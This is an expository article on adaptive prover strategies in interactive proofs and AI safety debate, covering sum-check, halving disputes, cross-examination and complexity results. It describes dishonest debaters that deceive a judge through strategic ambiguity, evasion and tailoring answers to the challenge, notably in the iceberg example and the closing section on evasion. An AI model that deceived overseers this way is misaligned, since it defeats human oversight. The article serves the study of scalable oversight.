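# Adaptive prover strategies in interactive proof and debate protocols

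## What is an adaptive prover strategy?

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted *prover* exchanges messages with a weaker *verifier* and tries to convince it that a statement is true. A *debate* is a variant in which two provers defend opposite answers to the same question and the verifier decides between them. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or communication solving a problem requires, have worked on such games since the 1970s. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have used them to model how people might supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

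A prover's strategy is *adaptive* when each of its messages may depend on everything said before, as replies in an ordinary argument usually do. This dependence becomes a technical problem when someone wants to shorten the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate a verifier needs to read, and one step of their argument deletes whole rounds that the verifier never reads. The provers did read those rounds, though, and their later messages may depend on them. Checking whether the deletion is harmless therefore requires a fairly precise definition of a strategy and of what it takes for one to win.

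### One prover

In the textbook draft *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) describe the exchange as a sequence of messages, each a function of the input and all earlier messages. Both parties hold the input x, a bit string that encodes the statement. The verifier V opens with a₁ = V(x), the prover P replies with a₂ = P(x, a₁), the verifier continues with a₃ = V(x, a₁, a₂), and so on. The full sequence of messages is called the *transcript*. At the end, the verifier computes a final function of the transcript to accept or reject. The verifier must run in time polynomial in the length of x, while the prover has no limit on its computing time.

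Such an exchange counts as a proof if it has two properties. *Completeness* means that when the statement is true, the honest prover, which follows the prescribed strategy, gets the verifier to accept. *Soundness* means that when the statement is false, any prover, whatever its strategy, has only a small probability of getting the verifier to accept. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) requires the honest prover to succeed with certainty and a cheating one to succeed with probability at most some small δ. Arora and Barak require only probabilities of at least 2/3 and at most 1/3, because repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict brings them as close as desired to 1 and 0, respectively.

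Soundness must hold against every prover strategy, including adaptive ones that tailor each lie to the question, whereas completeness requires only one good strategy. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prover has computed a message too long to send, and the verifier asks for a few bits of it. A prover that had settled on one message could only read off those bits, but an adaptive cheating prover can let its second answer depend on the first question, and so make up the message as the questions come in.

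The honest side needs adaptivity too, as an example from Arora and Barak shows. Marla claims she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one into each of two cups in random order, and she then tastes both and says which is which. They do this fifty times. If she cannot taste the difference, she gets all fifty right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. If she can, she succeeds only because each answer depends on the cups in front of her. A list of answers written in advance would do no better than guessing.

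Arora and Barak prove that if the verifier tosses no coins, a single prover can establish nothing that a written certificate could not. The prover can work out every question in advance and write down the whole transcript, and the verifier need only check that its own messages are the ones it would have sent. Adapting helps when the prover cannot foresee what it will have to answer. In Marla's case the uncertainty comes from coin tosses, but it can equally come from an opponent.

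### Two provers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the two-prover game for AI. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's running example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that Bob's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice's objection depends on Bob's answer. If he had said Hawaii, where an American needs no passport, she would have needed a different objection.

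The 2026 paper models this with single-bit messages. A function f, known to everyone, assigns 0 or 1 to each n-bit input x. Prover 0 argues that f(x) = 0 and Prover 1 argues that f(x) = 1, so exactly one of them is right on any given input, and that one is called the *honest prover*. They take turns sending messages α₁, β₁, α₂, β₂, …, αₖ, βₖ, where the α's come from Prover 0 and the β's from Prover 1. A *round* is one message from each prover, and the number of rounds k does not depend on x. A deterministic verifier M then reads some bits of the input and the transcript and outputs a verdict M(x, α, β), which is 0 or 1.

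An *adaptive strategy* for Prover 0 is then a function A that yields its next message from the input and the history:

αᵢ₊₁ = A(x, α₁, β₁, …, αᵢ, βᵢ)

Prover 1 has a function B of the same kind, except that it also sees Prover 0's message from the current round:

βᵢ = B(x, α₁, β₁, …, βᵢ₋₁, αᵢ)

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), both provers send their messages for a round simultaneously, each having seen only the earlier rounds. Provers can still take turns in this model by alternating empty messages, so the choice between the two conventions matters little, though the counts below assume turns.

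In this literature, "adaptive" can also describe a verifier whose choice of which bit to read next may depend on the bits it has already read. That sense concerns how the verifier reads a finished transcript, whereas a prover's adaptivity concerns how the transcript was written.

### How big is a strategy?

A two-round debate is small enough to draw. In this example, the input x is fixed and the verifier applies a toy rule. If Prover 0 opened with 0, it wins exactly when its second bit equals Prover 1's first bit. If Prover 0 opened with 1, it wins exactly when its second bit equals Prover 1's second bit. The arrows lead to verdicts, where 0 means Prover 0 wins and 1 means Prover 1 wins.

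```
start
├─ α1 = 0
│  ├─ β1 = 0
│  │  ├─ α2 = 0      β2 = 0 → 0     β2 = 1 → 0
│  │  └─ α2 = 1      β2 = 0 → 1     β2 = 1 → 1
│  └─ β1 = 1
│     ├─ α2 = 0      β2 = 0 → 1     β2 = 1 → 1
│     └─ α2 = 1      β2 = 0 → 0     β2 = 1 → 0
└─ α1 = 1
   ├─ β1 = 0
   │  ├─ α2 = 0      β2 = 0 → 0     β2 = 1 → 1
   │  └─ α2 = 1      β2 = 0 → 1     β2 = 1 → 0
   └─ β1 = 1
      ├─ α2 = 0      β2 = 0 → 0     β2 = 1 → 1
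      └─ α2 = 1      β2 = 0 → 1     β2 = 1 → 0
```

A prover that ignored its opponent would need a fixed list of two bits. Prover 0 has four possible lists, and all of them lose. If it plans to play 0 and then 0, Prover 1 opens with 1. If it plans to play 0 and then 1, Prover 1 opens with 0. The two lists that start with 1 lose because Prover 1 speaks last and can always make its final bit differ.

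A full strategy has an entry for every position at which the prover might have to speak. With two rounds, Prover 0 has five entries, one for the start and one for each of the four positions possible after the first round. Prover 1 has ten, two for the first round and eight for the second. With k rounds, Prover 0 has (4ᵏ − 1)/3 entries and Prover 1 has twice as many, so both totals grow exponentially with k.

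| Rounds | Fixed list, either prover | Full strategy, Prover 0 | Full strategy, Prover 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 349,525 | 699,050 |
| 20 | 20 | 366,503,875,925 | 733,007,751,850 |

This is the table for one input, and a strategy needs such a table for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

A prover that follows its own table never uses the entries for positions that come after a move it would not have made. Without those entries, Prover 0 needs only 2ᵏ − 1 and Prover 1 needs 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2, which is three and six for the two-round debate. The trimmed table still roughly doubles with every round, because it has to cover every move the opponent might make. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes the same problem in a debate about whether a player has kept to its strategy. The strategy is exponentially large, too large to write down within the debate,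 but any particular run depends on only a much smaller part of it. In the bit-by-bit model, a run uses exactly k entries from each prover's trimmed table, and the rest cover moves the opponent could have made but didn't.

Prover 0 can always win the toy game by opening with 0 and then copying whatever Prover 1 says. Four of its 32 possible full tables are winning, and they differ only in the two entries that this strategy never uses.

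### What it takes to win

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a valid debate for f by two conditions, written with the logical symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists"). When f(x) = 1, the verifier M must satisfy

∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ : M(x, α, β) = 1

and when f(x) = 0, it must satisfy

∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ : M(x, α, β) = 0

The upper line means roughly that, whatever Prover 0 says first, Prover 1 has a reply such that, whatever Prover 0 says next, Prover 1 again has a reply, and so on until Prover 1's last reply makes the verdict 1. Likewise, the lower line means that Prover 0 has an opening such that, whatever Prover 1 answers, Prover 0 has a continuation, and so on until the verdict is 0 whatever Prover 1's final bit is.

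The order of the quantifiers determines whether Prover 0 can adapt. In ∃α₁ ∀β₁ ∃α₂ ∀β₂, the message α₂ comes after β₁, so Prover 0 can choose it based on β₁. Moving both of Prover 0's choices to the front gives ∃α₁ ∃α₂ ∀β₁ ∀β₂, where Prover 0 must fix both messages in advance and still win against every β₁ and β₂. The toy game satisfies the first formula but not the second.

"For every" also has to be taken literally. The honest prover needs a winning reply to each move its opponent could make, including foolish ones. In the vacation debate described by Irving and colleagues, if Alice responds to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Switching is a foolish move for Alice under those rules, but Bob's strategy must still cover it. The strategy can't rely on a competent opponent avoiding such moves. The dishonest prover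 is defending the wrong answer in a game the honest one can win, so every move it has loses against correct play. It therefore has no reason to prefer sensible moves, and may as well try any that its opponent forgot to prepare for.

These two conditions are debate's counterparts to completeness and soundness for a single prover. If the disputed claim is "f(x) = 1", completeness means that when the claim is true, the honest Prover 1 wins against every possible Prover 0. Soundness means that when it is false, the honest Prover 0 wins against every possible Prover 1. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for randomness by requiring the verifier to accept true claims with probability above one half and false ones with probability below one half. In a single-prover proof, a verifier given a false claim hears only from a dishonest prover, but in debate it also hears from an honest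 one. This helps the verifier greatly, but Guan and colleagues point out that assuming an honest prover is always present is a strong assumption.

"Wins against every opponent" means that a single strategy, chosen before the opponent is known, beats all of them. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, contrast this with a weaker guarantee from an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which each dishonest strategy is beaten by some counter-strategy, possibly a different and complicated one each time. In the finite game described here, where provers have unlimited power and all messages are public, the two guarantees are equivalent, because if no single strategy of Prover 0 beat every opponent, Prover 1 would have a strategy that nobody beats. When computing power is limited, the weaker guarantee can hold without the stronger one. Li and colleagues also consider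 the stronger guarantee a better target for training, since a model can then learn to play well without tailoring its play to a particular opponent.

### The value of a position

Whether a prover can win from a given point on depends only on the tree below that point, not on who is honest or how the debate got there. One can calculate it by working backwards from the verdicts. A finished transcript has the value that the verifier assigns to it, 0 or 1. If it is Prover 1's turn, the position's value is the maximum of the next positions' values, so it is 1 when at least one of them is 1. If it is Prover 0's turn, the value is the minimum, so it is 0 when at least one of them is 0.

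In the toy game, after α₁ = 0 and β₁ = 1, Prover 0 can play α₂ = 0, which leads to verdict 1 whatever follows, or α₂ = 1, which leads to verdict 0. Prover 0 picks α₂ = 1, so the position has value 0. The position after α₁ = 0 and β₁ = 0 also has value 0, because Prover 0 can play α₂ = 0. Both of Prover 1's replies to α₁ = 0 therefore lead to positions of value 0, so that opening has value 0. After α₁ = 1, Prover 1 can always reach verdict 1 with its last bit, so every position on that branch has value 1 as long as Prover 1 still has that bit to play. Prover 0 therefore opens with α₁ = 0, and the debate has value 0.

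From a position whose value is the player's own number, a winning strategy is to always move to another position with that value. Such a move always exists, and every move the opponent can make also leads to a position with that value. A prover can therefore lose a winning position only by its own mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that replacing each "for every" in the verifier's rule with an AND over the two values of that bit, and each "there exists" with an OR, gives a formula for f. Every debate has exactly one value on every input, because the negation of "for every α there is a β with verdict 1" is "there is an α such that every β gives verdict 0." Every verifier therefore decides some function, and the designer of a protocol has to find a verifier that decides f.

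The judge of a debate sees only one path through the tree of possible debates. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on all possible continuations, yet a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good. How much the path reveals depends on whether the players would have exploited a mistake.

### Who knows the input?

The 2026 paper contradicts itself about whether the provers know the input x. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce the model, they write that the verifier knows x and the provers do not. A page later, they mention in passing that both provers see it.

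The later statement must be the right one. In the formal conditions x comes before the messages, so the winning α₁ can depend on x, which requires a prover that sees x. The proofs also rely on the provers seeing x. In one, Prover 0 writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes f(x), which requires x, and in another the honest messages are described as replies "on input" a given string. In earlier work, Irving and colleagues show the question to both agents, and the 2023 paper gives all parties a common input. Reading A and B as functions of x and the history, as above, corrects the slip without affecting the results.

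### Models as provers, people as verifiers

Interactive proofs appeal to AI safety researchers because they are a way for weak parties to get reliable answers from strong ones. In an example used in the 2023 paper and again by Chen and colleagues, a developer wants to train a language model to draft legal contracts, where a single bad clause can be expensive. To judge one draft properly, an expert would have to read all of it, which would yield one training example. With debate, one model defends the draft, another attacks it, and the expert rules only on the few passages the argument leads to. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe a setup in which the two models are trained against each other, and each question the verifier puts to human judgment represents a question to a human rater.

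A language model also fits the definition of a strategy fairly well, because it takes the question and the debate so far and produces the next message. It computes each message when needed rather than looking it up in a stored table, which is why limits on its computing power matter later on.

The classical theory fits human verifiers less closely because its verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses, and people do not. Defining a winning strategy also does not ensure that a trained model will play it. Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

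## What do provers gain by adapting, and how can a protocol limit it?

Adapting helps honest provers as well as liars, so a protocol that prevented all adapting would also take away the honest side's best tool. A designer can instead control how much each prover knows when it has to commit to an answer. In a single-prover proof, this control can be enough to defeat a liar with unlimited computing power.

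### A sum worked by hand

*Sum-check* is an interactive proof for the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. With n variables there are 2ⁿ such inputs, too many for the verifier to compute the sum directly. *SUMCHECK Quickie* (2023) explains that with sum-check, the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial only once.

Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁x₂, with arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 matters, so 15 equals 4. On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), g equals 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true total is 3. An honest prover claims 3, and the protocol goes as follows.

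1. The prover leaves x₁ open, writes X for it, and adds up over x₂ only. That gives g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 2X = 3X, which it sends.
2. The verifier checks that this polynomial is linear, as it should be here, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. They do, since 0 + 3 = 3. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 10, the *challenge*, and sends it. Suppose it picks 5.
3. The prover now has to defend the value of its polynomial at 5, which is 15, or 4. It fixes x₁ = 5, leaves x₂ open and sends g(5,X) = 5 + 5X.
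4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and they do, since 5 + 10 = 15. It picks a second challenge, say 7, and works out g(5,7) = 40 for itself, which is 7. The prover's polynomial 5 + 5X also gives 7 there, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4. It can't start with 3X, because the values of 3X at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send a different linear polynomial, which agrees with 3X at one point at most. For at least ten of the eleven possible challenges, the prover then has to defend a false value in the next round, where the same limit applies. Its chance of succeeding is at most one in eleven with the first challenge and, if that fails, one in eleven with the second, for a total of at most about 17%.

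A larger modulus makes the risk negligible. Two different polynomials of degree at most d over a finite field F, such as the integers modulo a prime, agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. This is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, as stated in Katz's *ZK Proofs*. A lying prover gets one such chance per variable, so with a hundred variables, degree 3 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, its total chance of success is at most about 10⁻¹⁶.

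The liar in this calculation can adapt by choosing its second polynomial however it likes after seeing the first challenge. This helps it little, because by then it has already sent a wrong polynomial and can't change it.

Everything changes if the prover learns the first challenge before it sends its first message. Suppose it knows that the challenge will be 5. It looks for a polynomial a + bX that passes the check on the total and also happens to have the true value at 5:

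2a + b = 4 and a + 5b = 4 (modulo 11)

The solution is a = 3 and b = 9, so the prover sends 3 + 9X. The values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 12, which add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11, as the verifier expects. At the challenge, 5, the value is 3 + 45 = 48, which is also 4 and matches the honest polynomial 3X. The false claim about the total has now become a true claim about the value at 5, so the prover can honestly send 5 + 5X and pass whatever the second challenge is. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor answers a student's question about this by saying that a cheating prover needs only the first challenge to be "golden".

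In this example, a prover that knew the challenge in advance could cheat unless the challenge was 6. Modulo 11, 6 acts as one half because 2 · 6 = 12 ≡ 1. A linear polynomial's value at one half is half the sum of its values at 0 and 1, so a wrong total forces a wrong value at 6. With polynomials of degree two or more, the prover can cheat on any challenge it knows in advance.

### Order or secrecy?

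The soundness of sum-check therefore depends on the prover sending its polynomial before the verifier tosses its coins. The verifier can then toss them openly, and its messages are just the results. Complexity theorists call such a proof *public-coin*.

In other proofs, secrecy appears to matter. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) uses a well-known example in which the prover claims that two networks differ in structure. The test works like Marla's with the two drinks. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A prover that saw the secret choice would pass every time, even if the two were the same network under different labels.

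Goldwasser and Sipser showed in the 1980s that every private-coin proof has a public-coin counterpart with almost the same number of rounds. In the public-coin version of the example, the prover shows that the verifier could have sent many different messages. If neither network has symmetries, there are 2 · n! shuffled networks when the two differ and only n! when they don't. The verifier announces a random rule that gives each network a short code, names a random code, and asks for a shuffled network with that code. A prover with twice as many networks to choose from can find one more often. Here too, the verifier asks its random question only after everything it tests is fixed, because the number of possible networks depends only on the input.

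The conversion can make the honest prover's work grow faster than any polynomial. Arnon and Rothblum show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no general-purpose method of this kind avoids that growth for all proofs with efficient provers. A protocol designer who cares about the honest prover's running time may therefore still want to keep some coins secret.

### IP = PSPACE

Sum-check led to Shamir's proof that *IP* equals *PSPACE*, one of the best-known theorems in complexity theory. *IP* is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a single prover and a polynomial-time verifier. *PSPACE* is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input length, with no limit on time.

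As MIT's *sumcheck* lecture notes point out, one direction is fairly easy. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and work out the best prover's chance of success. The hard direction is to give every PSPACE problem an interactive proof. Each such problem reduces to deciding whether a formula of alternating "for every" and "there exists" is true, like the condition for winning a debate. To turn the formula into arithmetic, one takes its values a and b when a bit is 0 and 1, then multiplies them for "for every" or combines them into 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) for "there exists". The prover then defends the result one variable at a time, much as in sum-check, with extra steps that keep the polynomials' degrees low.

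In effect, this is a debate in which one side plays at random. If coin tosses can replace the second prover, why do AI safety researchers want one?

Their reason is that people's judgments aren't polynomials. The verifier above could work out g(5,7) in its last step, although the original question was only about 0s and 1s, because a formula has a value at such points. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but there is no fact about what they would say if one bit of the clause were a 5. Chen and colleagues model human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers single questions, and explain that IP = PSPACE fails for computations that use an oracle, while the corresponding theorem for debate still holds.

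Chen and colleagues would still prefer to do without the second prover, because debate requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that using a single prover can't work for every computation. If the result depends on every one of many human judgments, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. They argue that this requirement is natural because people make mistakes anyway.

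The complete list of questions that the computation would put to people is too long to send, so the verifier asks the prover for a few entries. The verifier can check an answer by putting the same question to a person. But it can't easily check that the question belongs on the list, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. In a first version of the protocol, the prover only had to show that the later questions followed from some list close to the real one. Many lists may meet this condition, so the prover could adapt by choosing among them after seeing which entries the verifier requested.

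To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the prover start by sending a checksum, a short string computed from a long one, of each part of the list. With each later answer, the prover must show that the list behind the answer matches the checksum. This ties the prover to a single list, even though the verifier has never read it in full. As in sum-check, the prover commits before learning which part the verifier will test. The number of human judgments needed then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε and to the number of layers of questions that depend on one another.

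### Halving a dispute

In a debate, an opponent can test the prover's claims in place of random coin tosses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below some very large number 2ⁿ. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't go through all 2ⁿ of them. So Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to test.

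There are six primes below 16. In the following debate, Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 · 5, so Bob wins. The judge's only other task was to check in each row that Alice's two counts added up to the total she had claimed before.

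Bob wins because he can adapt. If Alice had known that he would dispute the upper half every time, she would have split her claimed seven primes into 5 in the lower half and 2 in the upper half. Bob would then have followed true counts all the way to 15, which Alice would correctly have said is not prime. Any other fixed plan also leads to a single number, so Alice can put her mistake somewhere else if she knows the plan. With 2ⁿ numbers, picking halves at random would find a single mistake with probability 2⁻ⁿ, whereas Bob can find it in n rounds if he knows the true counts.

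Alice can adapt as well. After Bob disputes the upper half, she can choose whether to put the extra prime between 8 and 11 or between 12 and 15. But she has already said that there are three primes between 8 and 15, so her next two counts must add up to three, and at least one of them must be wrong.

The same method works for a long computation. One debater names the state of the machine at the end and at the midpoint, the other picks the half that contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until only a single step is in dispute. A computation of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. The computation must be deterministic, as Irving and colleagues note, and the debaters must be able to write out its state in full.

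Debate generally gains power with every reply. A judge who answers the question alone can solve only problems in *P*, those solvable in polynomial time. With one message from one debater, the judge can handle *NP*, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The opponent's reply and each message after it take debate up one more level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of messages may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, those solvable with polynomial memory. It can't solve more, because a machine with polynomial memory can calculate the value of the debate tree one branch at a time.

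These results assume optimal play. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) points out that the judge may be unable to verify that the final answer is correct, and then trusts it only because an optimal debater would have given it. In the example with the primes, the judge learns that 15 isn't prime, which shows that Alice's argument was wrong, but never checks that there are six primes below 16.

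### A claim with two meanings

Most arguments are in ordinary language, which leaves more room for interpretation than Alice's counts did. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments in which a team at OpenAI had people debate tricky physics questions in front of non-expert judges. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

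In the early, free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject. The team then introduced rules that resembled halving. Each debater made a short argument of two to four claims, the other objected to some part of it, and the next round dealt with only one of the objections. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, so the debaters couldn't say precisely what they meant, and the dishonest one took advantage of that.

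One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air inside it, or just the ice. When the air escapes, more ice goes below the waterline, so the displacement due to the ice alone does increase. But that ice only takes the place of the air, so the total amount of water displaced stays the same.

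| What the honest debater challenges | What "the iceberg" then means | How the dishonest debater escapes |
|---|---|---|
| The displacement increases | The ice alone | More ice is now under water, so the claim is true |
| The water therefore spills over | The ice and the air | If their joint displacement increased, the water would indeed rise |

Neither meaning makes the whole argument work, but the dishonest debater can still defend each part on its own because it waits for the challenge before deciding what it meant. Sum-check prevents this by making the prover commit to a claim before it sees the challenge. A prover that already knew the challenge could always choose a false claim that holds at the point being checked.

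The honest debater can try to explain the trick to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found this unreliable, even with a concept as familiar as volume. The judge also can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because with so little space an honest debater will be ambiguous too.

The problem gets worse when a single clarifying question isn't enough. Suppose the debaters are halving a computation of 2ⁿ steps, and the machine's state is too long for the judge to read, so the dishonest debater can only describe the states at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Among the exact middle states that fit the description, a huge number may follow from some possible starting state and a huge number may lead to some possible final state, even if none does both. The honest debater knows something is wrong but can't tell which half to challenge, and no reasonable number of further questions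 will settle it.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The remedy that Barnes and colleagues propose lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. They call this *cross-examination*, a name that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave to a different move, in which one debater writes out a computation and the other names one faulty step. For a language model, it would work like this:

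1. The dishonest debater says that the iceberg's displacement increases. The system keeps a copy of the debater as it was just after it wrote this.
2. The honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only to that of the ice. The copy knows the debate up to its own claim and nothing that came after it.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. The honest debater may repeat the question, for example ten times, each time to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the other answers.
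4. The honest debater decides which part of the argument to challenge, and may show the judge one of the answers in place of an argument of its own.

If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because more ice under water doesn't make the tub overflow. If they usually answer "ice and air", it attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the copies disagree, it can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes up the judge's time only when a debater chooses to show an answer.

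The copy has to commit to its answers because its input doesn't include the honest debater's latest challenge. In an ordinary debate, a debater with strategy A answers a question q with A(x, h, q), where the history h includes that challenge. A copy answers with A(x, h′, q), where h′ ends with the original claim. Since x and h′ are fixed, the answer depends only on q. The debater has in effect filled in a table with an answer to every possible question before any is asked. The table is too large to write down, but the honest debater can look up any entry.

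The same method repairs the protocol that repeatedly halves a long computation to find an error. The honest debater can ask a copy for any bit of the machine's state at any step. If the copies have a definite answer for every bit, those answers form a complete record of the computation, and the honest debater can look for the faulty half as if its opponent had written the whole record down. The debaters eventually disagree about one step, which involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater then gives one of these bits a value that differs from the record, the honest debater asks earlier copies for that bit until it has a contradictory answer to show the judge.

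### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues conclude that questioning earlier copies raises the power of debate from PSPACE to *NEXP*. A problem is in NEXP if every yes-answer has a certificate that can be checked in exponential time. The certificate may be exponentially long, which is too long for the judge to read. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

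A map-colouring puzzle shows where the extra power of adapting comes from. A debater claims that it can colour four countries with three colours so that neighbours always differ, although each country borders the other three. This is impossible because two of the countries must share a colour. Suppose the judge has time to check only one border. In an ordinary debate, the opponent names two countries, and the debater says that one is red and the other blue. It would give the same answer for any other pair, so each answer passes the judge's check even though no valid colouring exists.

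If the opponent can question earlier copies, it asks one for the colour of the first country and another for the colour of the second. Neither copy knows which pair of countries the opponent has chosen. If the copies follow a fixed colouring, two neighbouring countries share a colour, and the opponent asks about those two. If they choose colours at random, the opponent asks about the same country again and shows the judge two different answers.

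For four countries, the debater could write down the whole colouring. But a short computer program can describe a map with 2ⁿ countries, and deciding whether three colours are enough for such a map is one of the hardest problems in NEXP. The certificate is a complete colouring, which is too long for the judge to read. The judge needs only two colours, because the opponent points to one border and the copies give the colours on either side of it.

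Complexity theorists had found the same effect long before, in proofs with two provers on the same side. The provers may agree on a plan beforehand, but after that they can't communicate, and each hears only its own questions. The verifier asks one of them for the colour of one country and the other for the colour of a neighbour, and sometimes asks both about the same country to check that their answers match. Separating the provers prevents them from adjusting one answer to fit the other, as a single prover that heard both questions could. The class of problems that such provers can prove to a polynomial-time verifier is *MIP*, and it equals NEXP. *Affine Relativization* gives a new proof of one half of this classic result, that every problem in NEXP has such a proof.

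Provers can prove more when neither hears the question put to the other, because this restriction hurts only dishonest provers. An honest prover can answer from its real colouring, but a prover that has no colouring needs to know the other question to fake its answer. The verifier can therefore trust answers to questions that were previously too easy to fake.

The classical setting and debate differ in who finds the mistake. In the classical setting, the verifier has to find it by asking random questions. On the map with four countries, a random border reveals a bad colouring with probability at least one in six. On a map with 2ⁿ countries, there may be only one bad border, and a random question would almost certainly miss it. In the classical proof, the verifier therefore asks the provers about a polynomial that encodes the whole colouring, so that a single mistake affects most of the possible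 questions. This encoding leads to the same difficulty with human judgment as in IP = PSPACE. In a debate, an opponent that knows the colouring points to the bad border, so no encoding is necessary. This assumes that the opponent really is an opponent and plays well.

The complexity of games follows a similar pattern. In *Constraint Logic*, two-player games with a polynomially bounded number of moves correspond to PSPACE, and bounded team games with hidden information correspond to NEXP. Copies of a debater that can't talk to one another are a team of this kind. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz limit adaptation more directly, by studying debates in which one side doesn't see some or all of the other side's messages.

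### What could go wrong

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggest two substitutes for copying in experiments with people. One relies on good faith. If a debater's answer surprises the person who asked, they return to the round the question was about, the debater settles on an answer, and they replay the debate from there.

The other substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate starts. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the current argument, Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate only as far as the original claim, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right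 half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always demand the test.

AI systems are easy to copy, but the argument also requires the honest debater to know how its opponent's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues say it would, because the two debaters are copies of each other and so each knows everything the other knows. Another commenter doubted that being copies guarantees this, since each might reasonably spend its effort on its own side. In reply, someone proposed letting the debaters share their internal computations as well as their trained parameters, but conceded that the details were uncertain.

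Training could also be unstable. A debater does best when its copies give the same answers as one another but its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. If teammates have an obvious way to agree on a move, the other team can predict it and beat it, but if they choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither team could do better by changing its own. In an ordinary debate, one can always calculate the value of a position by working backwards, but that requires everyone to see every message.

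Barnes and colleagues are also unsure what happens when a debater refuses to commit. A copy of the debater, asked whether a claim is true, might reply that the question is badly framed and that "true" and "false" don't really apply. This answer contradicts nothing and gives the honest debater no part of the argument to attack. They hope evasion puts a debater at a disadvantage, because a debater needs definite claims to make its case, and the honest debater can show the judge that its opponent wouldn't stand by one of them. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would rephrase its question to meet any reasonable complaint and then quote the evasive answer.

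The judge must then tell an evasive answer from a fair objection to a bad question. Barnes and colleagues call their general argument for the method "hand-wavy" and think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. Their formal argument also depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw once its opponent has committed. The honest debater may fail to find it when an argument is too large for either debater to check.

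## How can a verifier judge a debate while reading only a few bits?

The judge may have time to read only a little of an argument, even when both debaters can check it in full. The judge can still reach the right verdict if one debater has a reason to show it where to look.

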